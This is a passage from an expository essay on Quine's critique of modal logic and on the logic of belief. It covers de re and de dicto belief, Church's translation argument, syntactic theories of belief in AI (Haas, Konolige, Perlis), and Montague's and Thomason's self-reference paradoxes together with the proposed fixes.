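Quine had no grammatical objection to grade 1, where "necessary" is a predicate of sentences. If "necessary" means "analytic", or true by virtue of meaning, a grade 1 statement is a remark about the sentence "9 > 7". The grade 2 operator adds nothing if it is read the same way, but it tempts logicians to move to grade 3, where that reading fails. The grade 3 formula would become ∃x("x > 7" is analytic). Inside quotation marks, "x" is only a letter, so the quantifier has nothing to bind.

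Grade 3 therefore requires necessity to belong to things rather than sentences, which Quine thought made no sense. He argued this without using names. The number 9 is the only number that meets the condition x = √x + √x + √x ≠ √x, which implies that x is greater than 7. The number 9 also meets the condition that there are exactly x planets, which does not imply that x is greater than 7. Quine concluded that necessity holds between conditions, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the number itself, apart from any way of specifying it, is necessarily greater than 7. Baker (1978), in *Some Remarks on Quine's Arguments Against Modal Logic*, disputes that the argument avoids names and descriptions.

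Quine argued that accepting grade 3 means accepting what he called Aristotelian essentialism, the view that an object has some of its traits necessarily and others contingently, however anyone describes it. He tried to make this view look absurd with the example of someone who is both a mathematician and a cyclist. One might say that mathematicians are necessarily rational but not necessarily two-legged, and that cyclists are necessarily two-legged but not necessarily rational. But if we consider the person without regard to either grouping, Quine saw "no semblance of sense" in sorting that person's traits into necessary and contingent ones.

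A defender of grade 3 can change either the objects or the necessity. Carnap and the logician Alonzo Church changed the objects, by letting the variables range over concepts. The number 9 causes trouble because two conditions that are not necessarily equivalent can both single it out. So one might admit only objects for which this never happens: if F and G each single out the same object, then □∀w(Fw ↔ Gw). Quine proved that this rule makes every truth necessary. Take any true sentence p and any object y:

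1. The condition "w = y" singles out y.
2. Since p is true, the condition "p and w = y" also singles out y.
3. By the rule, □∀w((p ∧ w = y) ↔ w = y).
4. Putting y for w gives □((p ∧ y = y) ↔ y = y).
5. Since y = y is itself necessary, □p.

If any two conditions that single out the same object had to be necessarily equivalent, every truth would be necessary. From the fact that Mike is home, for example, it would follow that he is necessarily home. Quine expected the system in Carnap's *Meaning and Necessity* to satisfy this rule and so to collapse in this way. His proof is correct, but it refutes only the rule. It doesn't rule out a quantified modal logic that lets contingently equivalent conditions single out the same object. Quine acknowledged that such systems existed, but complained that he couldn't see how to interpret them.

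The other way out is to reinterpret the claim of necessity. The logician Arthur Smullyan did this in his reply to Quine's puzzle, *Modality and description* (1948). His solution relies on the same difference in scope as the sentence about the number of the speaker's fingers. Only the de re reading of the conclusion follows from the premises, and it is true because 9 is necessarily greater than 7. So the argument doesn't lead from truths to a falsehood. But this reading attributes a necessary trait to a number regardless of how it is described, which Quine said the defender would have to accept.

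Ruth Barcan Marcus published a system of quantified modal logic in 1946 and defended it in *Modalities and Intensional Languages*, at a 1962 colloquium where Quine was the commentator. She distinguished names from descriptions. She treated a name as a tag with no meaning of its own, so if "a" and "b" tag the same thing, "a is b" expresses the same thing as "a is a" and is just as necessary. "The number of planets" is a description, and its equivalence with 9 is contingent. Her system treats this equivalence as weaker than identity and does not allow substitution based on it inside the scope of □. She also suggested a way to tell when a description has become a name. If Venus stopped being the first star of the evening and we still called it the Evening Star, we would be using the phrase as a name.

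Marcus answers that the cyclist puzzle depends on a misplaced □. "Mathematicians are necessarily rational" means ∀x□(Mx → Rx), where M stands for "is a mathematician" and R for "is rational". If Ann is a mathematician, it follows that she is rational, but not that she is necessarily rational. That conclusion would require moving the □ from the whole conditional to Rx alone, which is not a valid step. This answer resolves the puzzle because it does not count rationality as a necessary attribute of anyone. The necessary attributes in Marcus's logic are trivial ones, such as being identical with oneself.

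The philosopher Saul Kripke went further in lectures at Princeton in 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*, and defended essential traits that are not trivial. Burgess, in *Modal Logic in the Modal Sense of Modality*, gives Kripke's example that Queen Elizabeth II could not have been the daughter of Harry Truman. A story in which Truman's daughter grows up to be Queen is about a different woman. Yet no one could learn who the Queen's father was from the meanings of words alone; that takes documents or a DNA test. So a truth can be necessary without being analytic, and necessity need not depend on how an object is described, as it seemed to in the number puzzle. Kripke's names and variables are rigid, meaning that they stand for the same object in every possible world.

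Divers argues that these replies confirm Quine's predictions. Quine had said that a defender of grade 3 would need essentialism, necessary identities and a more complicated logic of names. Kripke accepted all three, which Quine regarded as drawbacks. In 1990 Quine still said he could not "make sense of essentialism, or of metaphysical necessity" (quoted by Keskinen), but he added that his logical point had never been an argument against essentialism. By then the modal formulas had clear rules, which answered his grammatical complaint about necessity. His remaining objection was that science doesn't need such formulas.

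Girle (2010), in *Three Contrasts in Quine on Modality*, objects that Quine was wrong from the start to treat "necessary" as "analytic". Someone who says it isn't possible that it's raining at Uluru today doesn't mean that the weather follows from the meanings of words. Girle is right about this usage, but Quine had said he was discussing only the strict notion of necessity and leaving aside physical necessity and other readings.

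Rigid names help less with belief, as Tom's ignorance about Tully shows. Marcus conceded that even necessary equivalence does not allow substitution after "knows that", and took her example from Quine's review of one of her papers. When Quine wrote the review, he knew that one definition of identity was equivalent to itself but not that it was equivalent to a second definition, although it was a theorem of her system that the two were necessarily equivalent.

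### When are two beliefs the same belief?

The three-place repair for Ralph mentions attributes and propositions, but Quine called such intensions "creatures of darkness" in the same paper that introduced the repair. He objected that nobody had said clearly when two of them are the same. In *Word and Object*, he observed that part of learning the word "apple" is learning what counts as the same apple again. Sets are the same if they have the same members, but there seemed to be no comparable rule for propositions.

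Extensions can't replace intensions here, since someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, even though both sets are empty. The usual proposal is that two attributes are identical exactly when they are logically equivalent. Quine thought the notion of logical equivalence was obscure when extended beyond pure logic. He had also proved, given the logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, that if logically equivalent attributes are identical, then so are any attributes that apply to the same things. Attributes that aren't logically equivalent would then be identical, which contradicts the proposal. A defender could respond by rejecting one of the principles used in the proof, as Quine expected.

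The proposal has a simpler fault when applied to belief. If mathematical truths are analytic, it makes them all express one proposition, so anyone who believed that 2 + 2 = 4 would believe every theorem. Carnap proposed intensional isomorphism as a finer rule. Quine recounts that by 1960 critics had argued that it still treated too many sentences as expressing the same proposition, others had tightened it, and at least one critic was still finding faults.

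Marcus thought we could compare propositions as equivalent in various ways without treating them as things that have an identity. Quine's preferred substitutes have a similar problem. If belief relates a person to a sentence, we have to say which language the sentence belongs to, and Quine admitted that he didn't know what makes something one language rather than two. Someone writing a formal specification is in a better position, because they can stipulate when two sentences express the same proposition. Carnap's rule is that they do when they hold in the same state-descriptions. This is as clear as the rule for when two sets are identical, but it doesn't fit an agent that can believe one theorem and not another.

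Quine also described a way to keep belief reports without any objects of belief. In "Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline", we can treat everything after "Tom" as a single predicate, formed by adding "believes that" to a sentence. The report then refers only to Tom. This is the reverse of McCarthy's approach. As usual with a belief operator, Quine's method leaves us unable to say that Paul believes something that Elmer does not. Quine said that he could perhaps be indifferent to such sentences, since they tend to convey little. They may convey little in conversation, but a program that must act on everything Pat has told it needs them.

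### Rabbits, rabbit parts and Karl

Carnap had answered the charge of obscurity with tests, such as asking Karl whether he would call a unicorn a "Pferd". Quine replied that such tests presuppose translation, and that translation has no unique right answer.

Quine imagines a linguist who hears people say "Gavagai" when a rabbit is nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some translations that fit equally well: "There's a rabbit", "There are undetached rabbit parts" and "Rabbithood is manifesting itself there". The encyclopedia also distinguishes two claims that Quine at first made together.

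Quine called the proof of the claim about reference trivial. We can pair each physical object with its complement, meaning everything in space and time outside it, and reinterpret the whole language to match, so that "rabbit" is translated as "complement of a rabbit" and "white" as "complement of something white". Every sentence keeps its truth value, and speakers would assent and dissent just as before. Asking them whether they mean rabbits or complements of rabbits doesn't help, because their answer needs translating too.

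The stronger claim, about whole sentences, is that two complete schemes of translation could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet give translations of the same sentence that say different things overall. There are no realistic examples, since a scheme has to cover an entire language. Quine offered no proof and later called the claim a conjecture. There is some reason to doubt it. A scheme has to preserve the links between sentences and what people see, and also the links among sentences, since accepting one makes people more likely to accept others.

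Only the stronger claim, that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate, threatens Carnap's result. Under the scheme of complements, Karl still says no to the description of a unicorn, so "Pferd" still differs in meaning from a word for horses or unicorns. But if whole sentences are indeterminate, the linguist's description of the unicorn has no settled translation, and Karl's answer no longer determines whether "Pferd" covers unicorns. The robot's blueprint would not help, because it lets the investigator calculate how the robot is disposed to answer, and Quine was already granting the linguist all of Karl's dispositions. Quine's answer to Carnap therefore depends on a conjecture, though Carnap had no proof that one scheme would always be better than the others.

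### The double standard

Quine did not think belief reports were usually false or empty. In *Word and Object*, he suggested that "He believes there is a rabbit there" means roughly that he would assent to some sentence that he accepts under the same stimulations that prompt us to accept "There's a rabbit". The same account can cover a dog if a nonverbal disposition replaces assent.

For most beliefs he saw no such paraphrase. When we quote someone's exact words, we report a physical event, much as we might report a bird call. But to say what a person thinks, we imagine ourselves in their state of mind and say what would come naturally to us there. We do this even for a mouse. Quine called this an "essentially dramatic" act, and thought that how faithful it must be depends on our purpose. The same report of a belief could therefore count as true on one occasion and false on another, and sometimes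 it would be impossible to say which.

Quine saw an obstacle to defining belief and meaning in other terms. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano had revived the word "intentional" for the vocabulary of belief, desire and meaning, and Roderick Chisholm developed his thesis that we can explain these words only by using others of the same family. For example, we might say that "Gavagai" means "rabbit" because people assent to it when a rabbit is present. But they also assent when they mistakenly believe one is present, so the definition needs the word "believe". Quine avoided this difficulty by matching sentences to stimulations instead of rabbits, but he thought it came back with individual terms. If a term means "rabbit" because the speaker is disposed to apply it to exactly the things he believes to be rabbits, the definition still contains "believes". Carnap's criterion, which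 defines belief by assent to sentences, also fails, because liars assent to sentences they don't believe and dogs can't assent to sentences at all.

Quine accepted Brentano's thesis that intentional vocabulary can't be defined in other terms, and linked it to the indeterminacy of translation. He wrote that the thesis can be taken in either of two ways. Brentano concluded that the vocabulary is indispensable and that there should be an independent science of it, while Quine concluded that it has no scientific basis and that such a science would be empty. The thesis alone doesn't settle which conclusion is right. Quine needed the further premise that a vocabulary belongs in science only if it states physical facts, or at least explains something that physical vocabulary can't.

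Girle thinks Quine dismissed the science of the intentional too quickly. Logicians have since built systems for knowledge and belief by attaching an agent's name to □, starting with Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief*. Girle argues that such words are no longer confused if a theory gives a coherent account of how we use them. This is a good answer to the grammatical complaint but only a partial answer to the other, because we can use a consistent logic of belief to work out what follows from Ralph's believing something, but not what makes it true that he believes it.

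Quine's position was milder than "baseless" and "empty" suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he took most ascriptions of belief to be factual, and the facts to be states of the nerves. He objected that the vocabulary of belief also lets us form sentences to which no fact corresponds. His example was belief in the essential nobility of man, which may not differ from lip service in anything the believer does or would do. He excluded subjunctive conditionals from his idealized theory for similar reasons.

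This led him to recommend two notations, in a section he named "The Double Standard". For "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality", he allowed direct quotation and descriptions of organisms and their behavior, but no reports of belief. To clear up verbal confusion or make deductions easier, he advised tolerating "believes that", but without quantifiers over the things believed.

An engineer who writes a specification is doing the second kind of work, and the grammatical complaint fully applies to it. Suppose a security robot has two rules: turn away anyone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, and admit anyone whom Ralph believes not to be a spy. If "believes" is the three-place predicate, both rules apply to Ortcutt when he arrives, though Ralph has made no logical mistake. If it is the two-place predicate, the robot's action depends on whether its records list him as the man in the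 brown hat or the man from the beach. The designer has to choose a reading and handle the problem that comes with it, whatever they think about the place of belief in science.

The complaint about explanatory worth matters much less at the design stage. The designer can stipulate a language, a rule for when two beliefs are the same, and a purpose that fixes how exact a belief report must be, and need not claim that beliefs are part of the ultimate structure of reality. But once the robot exists, someone may have to check whether it believes what the specification requires, and they can do that only if there is a fact about what it believes.

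## Can a belief be treated as a relation to a sentence?

Quine complained that nobody could say when two propositions are the same. Two written sentences, however, are the same if they have the same letters in the same order. In the paper about Ralph and Ortcutt, Quine therefore suggested replacing propositions with sentences. Instead of "Ralph believes that there are spies", we can write "Ralph believes-true 'There are spies'", where "believes-true" is a predicate that relates a person to a sentence and the quotation marks form a name of the sentence. He treated the three-place form similarly, so that Ralph believes "y is a spy" satisfied by Ortcutt.

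The believer doesn't have to speak the language of the quoted sentence, or any language at all. Quine was willing to describe a mouse's fear of a cat as the mouse's "fearing true" an English sentence. He thought this was unnatural but not wrong, like describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise.

We have to name a language, because the same string of letters could be a sentence in two languages and mean different things in them. The full form is "w believes-true S in L". Quine argued that people who accept propositions cannot call this predicate obscure, because they can define it in terms they already accept, as "w believes the proposition that S means in L".

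### Church's German reader

In 1950 Alonzo Church had raised a different objection, against a similar proposal of Carnap's. Compare these two reports:

- Ralph believes that there are unicorns.
- Ralph believes the proposition that "There are unicorns" means in English.

In German, the upper report becomes "Ralph glaubt, dass es Einhörner gibt". The German version of the lower report still contains the words "There are unicorns", because it is about an English sentence. A German speaker who knows no English can understand the upper translation but can't infer the lower one from it. If translation preserves meaning, the English originals must also differ in meaning, so an analysis that equates them is wrong.

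Quine accepted this and thought it did little harm. The two reports are always true or false together, and he wanted nothing more because he doubted that sameness of meaning was a clear notion. His reply also works for someone writing a specification, who needs a predicate that holds in the right cases but doesn't need an exact synonym for "believes".

*Lifting the church-ban on quotational analysis* (2001) rejects the earlier replies to Church but disputes his assumption that quoted words can't be translated. We often use and mention words at the same time, and a translator may then translate them. For instance, the German edition of an English novel puts the quoted dialogue into German. *A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* tries to answer Church by removing the explicit reference to a language. It takes "Pierre believes that London is pretty" to mean that Pierre believes some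 sentence that translates "London is pretty". This works even if Pierre speaks only French, but it makes belief reports depend on translation, which Quine thought had no unique right answer.

Church used his argument again in 1954, to defend the view that synonyms can be swapped even in reports of belief and doubt. German has no single word for "fortnight" and uses a phrase that means "period of fourteen days". Suppose we report that someone doubts that a consulate lasted a fortnight but does not doubt that it lasted a period of fourteen days. Translated into German, the report is a contradiction. Church concluded that nobody can be in this state, and that the person's real doubt is about English words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* defends him against several critics and concludes that "believes that" resists any analysis in terms of sentences.

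This may be right about the English word "believes". But a program can store "Lawyers are wealthy" without storing "Attorneys are wealthy", so it may answer yes when asked whether lawyers are wealthy but not when asked whether attorneys are. Anyone who specifies such a program needs to record this difference, and can do so by quoting the sentences.

### Quotation as spelling

A quotation is an odd sort of name, because it has a whole sentence inside it. Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, showed how to replace it with an ordinary term. We give a name to each letter and sign, of which there are finitely many, and introduce a symbol for "followed by". With ⌢ as the symbol, a name of the word "Cicero" is:

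cee⌢eye⌢cee⌢ee⌢ar⌢oh

We can spell out "Cicero denounced Catiline" in the same way, and Tom then stands in the believes-true relation to the string of letters that this long term refers to. The fact that Cicero is Tully no longer causes trouble, because the report contains names of letters where it used to contain a name of Cicero. The names of letters pass the substitution test. If we replace "cee" with "the third letter of the alphabet", the term still refers to the same string and the report keeps its truth value. Quine compared the grammar of such terms to that of addition in arithmetic.

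Quine concluded that scientific language can include de dicto attitudes. He had kept reports of belief out of his strictest notation in *Word and Object*, but now he thought that predicate logic could "take them in stride along with natural science". The remaining oddity of mental predicates was "purely semantic". Each instance of a belief is a state of some nervous system, which neurology can in principle describe. But the classification that groups many such states as the belief that it is raining does not connect usefully with the causal laws of natural science. Quine still considered mental predicates indispensable to the social sciences and everyday life.

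Quine did not extend this acceptance to de re attitudes. "There are some whom Ralph believes to be spies" can't become ∃x(Ralph believes-true "x is a spy"), because, as with necessity, the quantifier can't bind a letter inside quotation marks. A three-place predicate would fix the grammar, but Quine saw no adequate guidelines for deciding which thing in the world a thought is about. To give the report empirical content, he wrote, we would have to question Ralph and compile some of his de dicto beliefs. At best, we can use the de re report to work out where to look for them.

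The designer of the security robot could follow Quine's advice by storing the sentences that Ralph accepts, such as "The man in the brown hat is a spy". The robot would still need some way to match the descriptions in those sentences with the people who arrive at the door, because the advice only moves this task out of the logic of belief.

### Beliefs as entries in a database

For Quine, a person reporting a belief quotes a sentence of his own, which he chooses by imagining himself in the believer's place. This let Quine say that a cat believes "A mouse is in there". Some AI researchers instead treat the sentence as something inside the believer.

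Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, began with the way programmers work. To make a program believe that snow is white, a programmer devises a notation for facts, writes something like "(white snow)", and adds it to the expressions that represent the program's beliefs. Haas proposed to describe people as if they worked like this too. McCarthy's telephone puzzle then has a short solution:

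- Believes(pat, "telephone(mike) = 333-3333")
- telephone(mary) = telephone(mike)

We can't infer from these lines what Pat believes about Mary's number. The upper line contains a name of a string, and "telephone(mike)" is only part of that string. If Pat's database has no sentence that gives Mary's number, and he can't derive one, he can't answer when someone asks for it.

The method can also capture fine differences in how an agent represents a thing. Haas considers someone who knows that Mary's telephone number is six times thirty-one squared. The product is 5766 in every possible situation, so an account based only on the situations compatible with the person's beliefs implies that they know Mary's number. We wouldn't normally say so, because they couldn't dial it without doing the multiplication. To know the number in the usual sense, they need the right kind of expression for it.

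The right kind of description depends on the purpose. In another of Haas's examples, you are lost in a strange city with John. He asks whether you know where you both are, and you say no. You then telephone Mary for directions. She asks whether you know where John is, and you say yes and hand him the phone. Both times you know that John is "right here", which is useful for Mary's purpose but not for John's.

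*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) gives an agent an initial set of sentences and a process for deriving others. The agent believes the sentences it can derive, which need not include all the logical consequences of the initial set. Suppose Pat starts with "telephone(mike) = 333-3333" and "telephone(mary) = telephone(mike)". He believes that Mary's number is 333-3333 if his rules let him substitute equals. Without such a rule, he may lack this belief even though it follows from his other beliefs.

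This is the main advantage for agents that reason imperfectly. A mathematics teacher knows that the axiom of choice entails that every set can be well-ordered, but shouldn't assume that students who accept the axiom also believe the theorem. With a list of the students' beliefs and their inference rules, the teacher can predict which conclusions they could reach. Haas wanted the prediction to also depend on the problem the students are trying to solve, because people infer things on purpose and stop when they have what they need. He thought the same about introspection. Someone who believes that snow is white may notice that they believe it, but does not form an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

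Goals can be sentences too. Quine said that his treatment of belief would carry over to wishing and striving, so a designer might give a robot a second list, of sentences that it tries to make true. If two of the robot's goals are incompatible, they jointly imply every sentence, but the robot doesn't have to adopt every sentence as a goal.

The drawback is that some of these fine distinctions don't matter. "Mike and Mary are home" and "Mary and Mike are home" are different entries, and a robot that stores one believes the other only if its rules connect them. Two robots with different internal notations share no beliefs until someone supplies a translation.

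Quotation also provides the objects that operators lack. "Joe believes everything Pat told him" becomes:

∀x(Told(pat, joe, x) → Believes(joe, x))

If a belief is a relation to a sentence, variables can range over the sentences an agent believes. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, wanted an agent to be able to consider that at least one of the sentences it believes is not true. But a language that lets agents generalize about sentences may also let them form self-referential sentences.

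### Montague's contradiction

In 1963 the logician Richard Montague proved that natural assumptions about a predicate of sentences can contradict each other. Let K be a predicate for what some agent knows, so that K'p' means that the agent knows the sentence p. Two of the assumptions are about K:

- Factivity: for every sentence p, K'p' → p. The agent knows only truths.
- Necessitation: if the theory proves p, it also proves K'p'. The agent knows whatever we can prove in the theory that describes it.

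The third assumption is that the theory contains enough arithmetic to express statements about its own sentences, each coded as a number. We can then build a sentence d that is equivalent to "The agent does not know d". The construction is easier to follow if we add a substitution function directly, as Perlis does. In a simplified version, fill(x) takes the name x of a formula with one blank and returns the name of the sentence formed by putting x in the blank.

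Let R be the formula ¬K(fill(y)), where y is the blank. Putting the name of R in the blank gives the sentence ¬K(fill('R')), which is d. By definition, fill('R') is the name of the sentence we get by putting 'R' in the blank of R. That sentence is d, so fill('R') = 'd'. Substituting 'd' for fill('R') in d gives "d if and only if ¬K'd'". More generally, the diagonal lemma guarantees that for any formula B(x) with one free variable, some sentence G is provably equivalent to B('G'). *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* states this lemma for formal arithmetic.

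The contradiction takes six lines:

1. d ↔ ¬K'd' (by the construction of d)
2. K'd' → d (factivity)
3. K'd' → ¬K'd' (from 2 and 1)
4. ¬K'd' (from 3, since anything that implies its own negation is false)
5. d (from 4 and 1)
6. K'd' (necessitation, applied to 5)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

The construction depends on exchanging fill('R') for 'd' after K. We can make this exchange because K is an ordinary extensional predicate, and its extensionality was the reason for using a predicate. If K were an operator, it would attach to a sentence instead of a name, so "¬K(fill(y))" would be ungrammatical. Standard operator logics of knowledge include counterparts of factivity and necessitation and are consistent. According to Perlis, Montague's result therefore led researchers to favor operators over predicates.

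Suppose that K'd' means that a robot has the sentence d in its database. Such a robot is possible. If the database contains d, then d is false and the robot has stored a falsehood, which factivity rules out. If the database does not contain d, then d is true and the robot has missed a truth, which necessitation rules out. So the theorem shows that the two assumptions cannot both hold for the agent, and the designer has to decide which of them to relax, or for which sentences.

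### A believer who believes everything

Beliefs can be false, so one might hope that a theory of belief would be safer because it has no use for factivity. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a similar problem remains. Let B'p' mean that the agent believes p, and assume the following for all sentences p and q:

- B'p' → B'B'p'' (the agent believes that it has the beliefs it has)
- B'B'p' → p' (the agent believes that if it believes p, then p)
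- B'p' whenever p is logically valid
- B'p → q' → (B'p' → B'q') (the agent's beliefs are closed under modus ponens)

If such an agent also believes a suitable theory of arithmetic, it believes every sentence. The argument is close to Montague's, but it takes place among the agent's beliefs. Since the agent believes the consequences of arithmetic, it believes "d if and only if ¬B'd'", where d is now the sentence built with B. It also believes "if B'd', then d". Together these imply d, so the agent believes d and, by the principle about its own beliefs, also believes B'd'. But it can infer ¬B'd' from d, so it believes a contradiction and therefore every sentence.

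Thomason concludes that the agent believes everything. Unlike Montague's conclusion, this is not a contradiction in the theory that describes the agent. To derive a contradiction, we have to add the assumption that the agent never believes anything of the form "p and not p", as Bolander does in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*.

The least plausible of the four conditions is the agent's confidence that whatever it believes is true. A sensible agent suspects that some of its beliefs are false, even if it can't tell which, so it has little reason to accept every instance of this condition. The closure condition is also false of agents like Konolige's if their rules are incomplete. But logicians have since proved a similar result without assuming closure, so limited reasoning is not enough by itself to avoid such results.

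### Restricting, weakening and typing

The computer scientists Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed in 1988 to keep the assumptions but apply them to fewer sentences. Their "regular" sentences, as Bolander defines them, may apply K to the quotation of another regular formula but never directly to a variable. "There is a number that the agent knows to be Mike's" is regular:

∃x K'telephone(mike) = x'

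The sentence "Agent 1 believes that agent 2 has correct beliefs about when the train leaves" is also regular. Montague's d is not regular, because it applies K to fill('R'), which refers to a quoted sentence but isn't itself a quotation. Des Rivières and Levesque proved that we can add Montague's or Thomason's assumptions to arithmetic without contradiction if we apply them only to regular sentences.

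They proved this by translating from a modal logic with operators, but their restriction excludes the sentences that made the predicate attractive. For example, "The user believes that the system utters only what it believes" applies "believes" to a variable for whatever the system utters. We can still write this sentence, but we can't use the axioms to infer anything about an agent who knows or believes it.

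In 1998 Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus recovered many such sentences by allowing a variable after K if another predicate limits the variable's range. In the example, "the system utters x" can be the limiting predicate. Bolander proves that this is consistent using a model in which the limiting predicate applies only to regular sentences. A system that utters only sentences like "The train leaves at noon" fits this model, but one that talks about everything it believes may not.

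Bolander also explains why these restrictions work. We can draw an arrow from each sentence to the sentences on which its truth depends. A negation depends on the sentence it negates, and K'p' depends on p. The arrows from d lead through a negation to K'd' and back to d. If no chain that passes through negations goes on forever, we can assign truth values to all the sentences without conflict. Bolander uses this test to allow a few more sentences, including ones that apply K to an unrestricted variable outside any negation. His proof uses a model in which K'p' is true exactly when p is, for every regular p, so the agent in it knows every regular truth. The model proves that the axioms are consistent, but it gives us no reason to think they describe a realistic agent.

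*A syntactical approach to modality* (1992) restricts the language itself so that the self-reference in Montague's proof can't arise. This makes the approach safe from that proof, but it also limits the agent's ability to talk about its own sentences.

Another response is to give up an assumption such as necessitation. Without necessitation, the proof stops at line 5, and the theory proves both d and that the agent doesn't know d. It is hard to explain why a capable agent could never follow this five-line proof, even though agents with limited powers of reasoning commonly fail to know some theorems. If the agent followed the proof and added d to its database, d would become false.

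Perlis gives a simpler case of a belief that becomes false when the agent adopts it. An agent with exactly two beliefs notices that it has two, and this new belief brings the total to three. An agent can have an accurate description of the beliefs it held a moment ago, but adding that description to its beliefs may make the description out of date. Perlis therefore suspected that theories that treat beliefs as fixed are a poor way to study them.

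He also constructed a consistent theory that divides the assumptions between two predicates, belief and knowledge. The agent believes whatever the theory can prove, so necessitation holds for belief. It knows whatever it believes that is true, so factivity holds for knowledge. The truth predicate must also be restricted, because a predicate that satisfies "'p' is true if and only if p" for every sentence leads to the liar paradox. As a result, when b is a self-referential sentence like d, the theory proves that the agent believes "b or not b" but not that the agent knows it. The theory also defines belief as provability from a fixed set of axioms, so if the agent learns something new, the definition still describes what it could prove before.

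Typing splits K into a series of predicates. K₀ applies to sentences that don't mention knowledge, K₁ to sentences that may contain K₀, and so on. Since no predicate applies to sentences that contain it, we can't build d. But then no single predicate covers everything Pat knows, and levels can be impossible to assign when two agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs. If Pat believes that everything Joe believes is true, and Joe believes the same about Pat, each of these beliefs needs a higher level than the other.

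*A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* defends typing as more than a device for avoiding paradox. It argues that a generalization about sentences gets its truth conditions from its instances, so it has no truth conditions if it is one of its own instances. The paper also questions whether ordinary language contains genuine self-reference. Perlis takes the opposite view. He argues that a program that says "Mr. Smith is here" should be able to explain why it did not say "John is here", which requires it to refer to its own sentences and describe what would result from changing them. His examples make a good case for letting a program mention and alter its sentences, but they don't show that it needs a single knowledge predicate that applies to every sentence, including those that contain the predicate.

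### Operators with the same power

Perlis disputed the lesson that others had drawn from Montague. Operators had seemed safer, he argued, only because the languages that used them could say less. Suppose we treat "the agent knows that" as an operator, K, and want to express "The agent knows everything Pat told it". We need a truth predicate, so that we can say that for every sentence x that Pat told it, K(x is true). Perlis added a truth predicate that is consistent on its own, together with a substitution function. With these he could construct a sentence d such that:

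- d ↔ ¬K('d' is true)

His truth predicate still satisfies "'d' is true if and only if d" for this sentence. By necessitation and closure, K('d' is true) is equivalent to K(d). So d is equivalent to ¬K(d), and the contradiction follows as it did for Montague. The proof works for any operator that obeys factivity, necessitation and closure, including those in the standard logics of knowledge.

Perlis also derived a contradiction without any names of sentences. He used an operator Sub(P, Q, A) that is equivalent to the result of replacing every occurrence of A in P, except the last, with Q. For any sentence P, consider:

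Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

If we carry out the substitution, we get the negation of this very sentence. This proof is less damaging to operators, because it doesn't involve knowledge or belief. It shows that unrestricted substitution is dangerous, and someone who uses operators for belief can refuse to add Sub. The result about the truth predicate is harder to dismiss, because people have a good reason to want such a predicate.

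More recent work has tried to combine operators with a suitable truth predicate. Halbach and Welch replace the predicate "is necessary" with "is necessarily true", in which "necessarily" is an operator and "is true" is a predicate. "All laws of physics are necessary" becomes "All laws of physics are necessarily true", which generalizes about laws while keeping necessity as an operator. They proved that this replacement works when some sentences are neither true nor false, and their method extends to other notions that logicians treat as operators. A designer could use it to express "Joe believes everything Pat told him" as "Joe believes, of everything Pat told him, that it is true". The restriction needed to avoid paradox then applies to the truth predicate, which has to be restricted anyway.

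## Does first-order logic produce contradictions about what an agent knows?

Montague's contradiction depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, AI researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argue that first-order logic has problems representing knowledge even in simple cases with no self-reference. They conclude that a program that reasons about other minds needs an intensional logic.

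*Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that would run a meeting room with microphones and displays, and keep track of what each person in the room believes. If someone missed part of the discussion and is about to act on old information, the program should tell them. To do this, it has to represent that a person does not know something true.

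### Moe and the manager

In their example, an agent r knows that the manager of a team is the most responsible person on it. That person is Moe, but r does not know that Moe is the manager. Peveler and colleagues treat "knows" as a first-order predicate K and derive a contradiction:

1. K(r, Manager(team, mostResponsible(team))) (premise)
2. ¬K(r, Manager(team, Moe)) (premise)
3. Moe = mostResponsible(team) (premise)
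4. K(r, Manager(team, Moe)) (from 1 and 3)
5. Contradiction (from 2 and 4)

Line 4 replaces "mostResponsible(team)" in line 1 with "Moe", as line 3 allows. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives the same argument about an agent who knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that the killer is Moe. Both arguments are the telephone puzzle with the agent's ignorance added as a premise, which turns a false conclusion into a contradiction.

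No interpretation makes lines 1 to 3 true together, although Peveler and colleagues describe this contradiction as derived "from true premises". First-order logic is sound, so anything it derives from true premises is true, and a contradiction is never true. The English sentences about Moe can all be true together, so the formulas must mean something different.

The difference is what "Manager(team, Moe)" stands for in line 2. A first-order predicate applies to terms, so as an argument of K this expression must refer to an object. If the object is a truth value, anyone who knows one truth knows them all. If it is a state of affairs made up of the team, Moe and the relation of managing, then line 1 relates r to the same state of affairs as line 2, because Moe is the most responsible person. In both cases, what r knows depends only on which person the inner term refers to. The derivation applies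 to every encoding with this feature and is a good reason to avoid such encodings.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2012), in *Given the Web, What is Intelligence, Really?*, make the much broader claim that extensional systems "can never hope to capture the inherent complexity of natural language". They try increasingly complex ways of representing knowledge in a first-order language and argue that all of them are inconsistent. Both 2017 papers cite this work to show that the trouble with Moe doesn't come from a naive encoding. But even if every encoding in the series is inconsistent, it doesn't follow that all first-order encodings are. That general claim would need a proof covering all of them, and one consistent encoding of the story about Moe would refute the claim.

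### Hiding what the agent knows

The Rensselaer group's own system is the deontic cognitive event calculus, where "deontic" means that it covers obligations. Its core is the event calculus, a first-order theory of events and their effects over time. The group adds modal operators to it for knowing, believing, desiring, intending, perceiving, communicating and being obliged. For example, K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t. Because φ is a formula, K is an operator even though it looks like a predicate.

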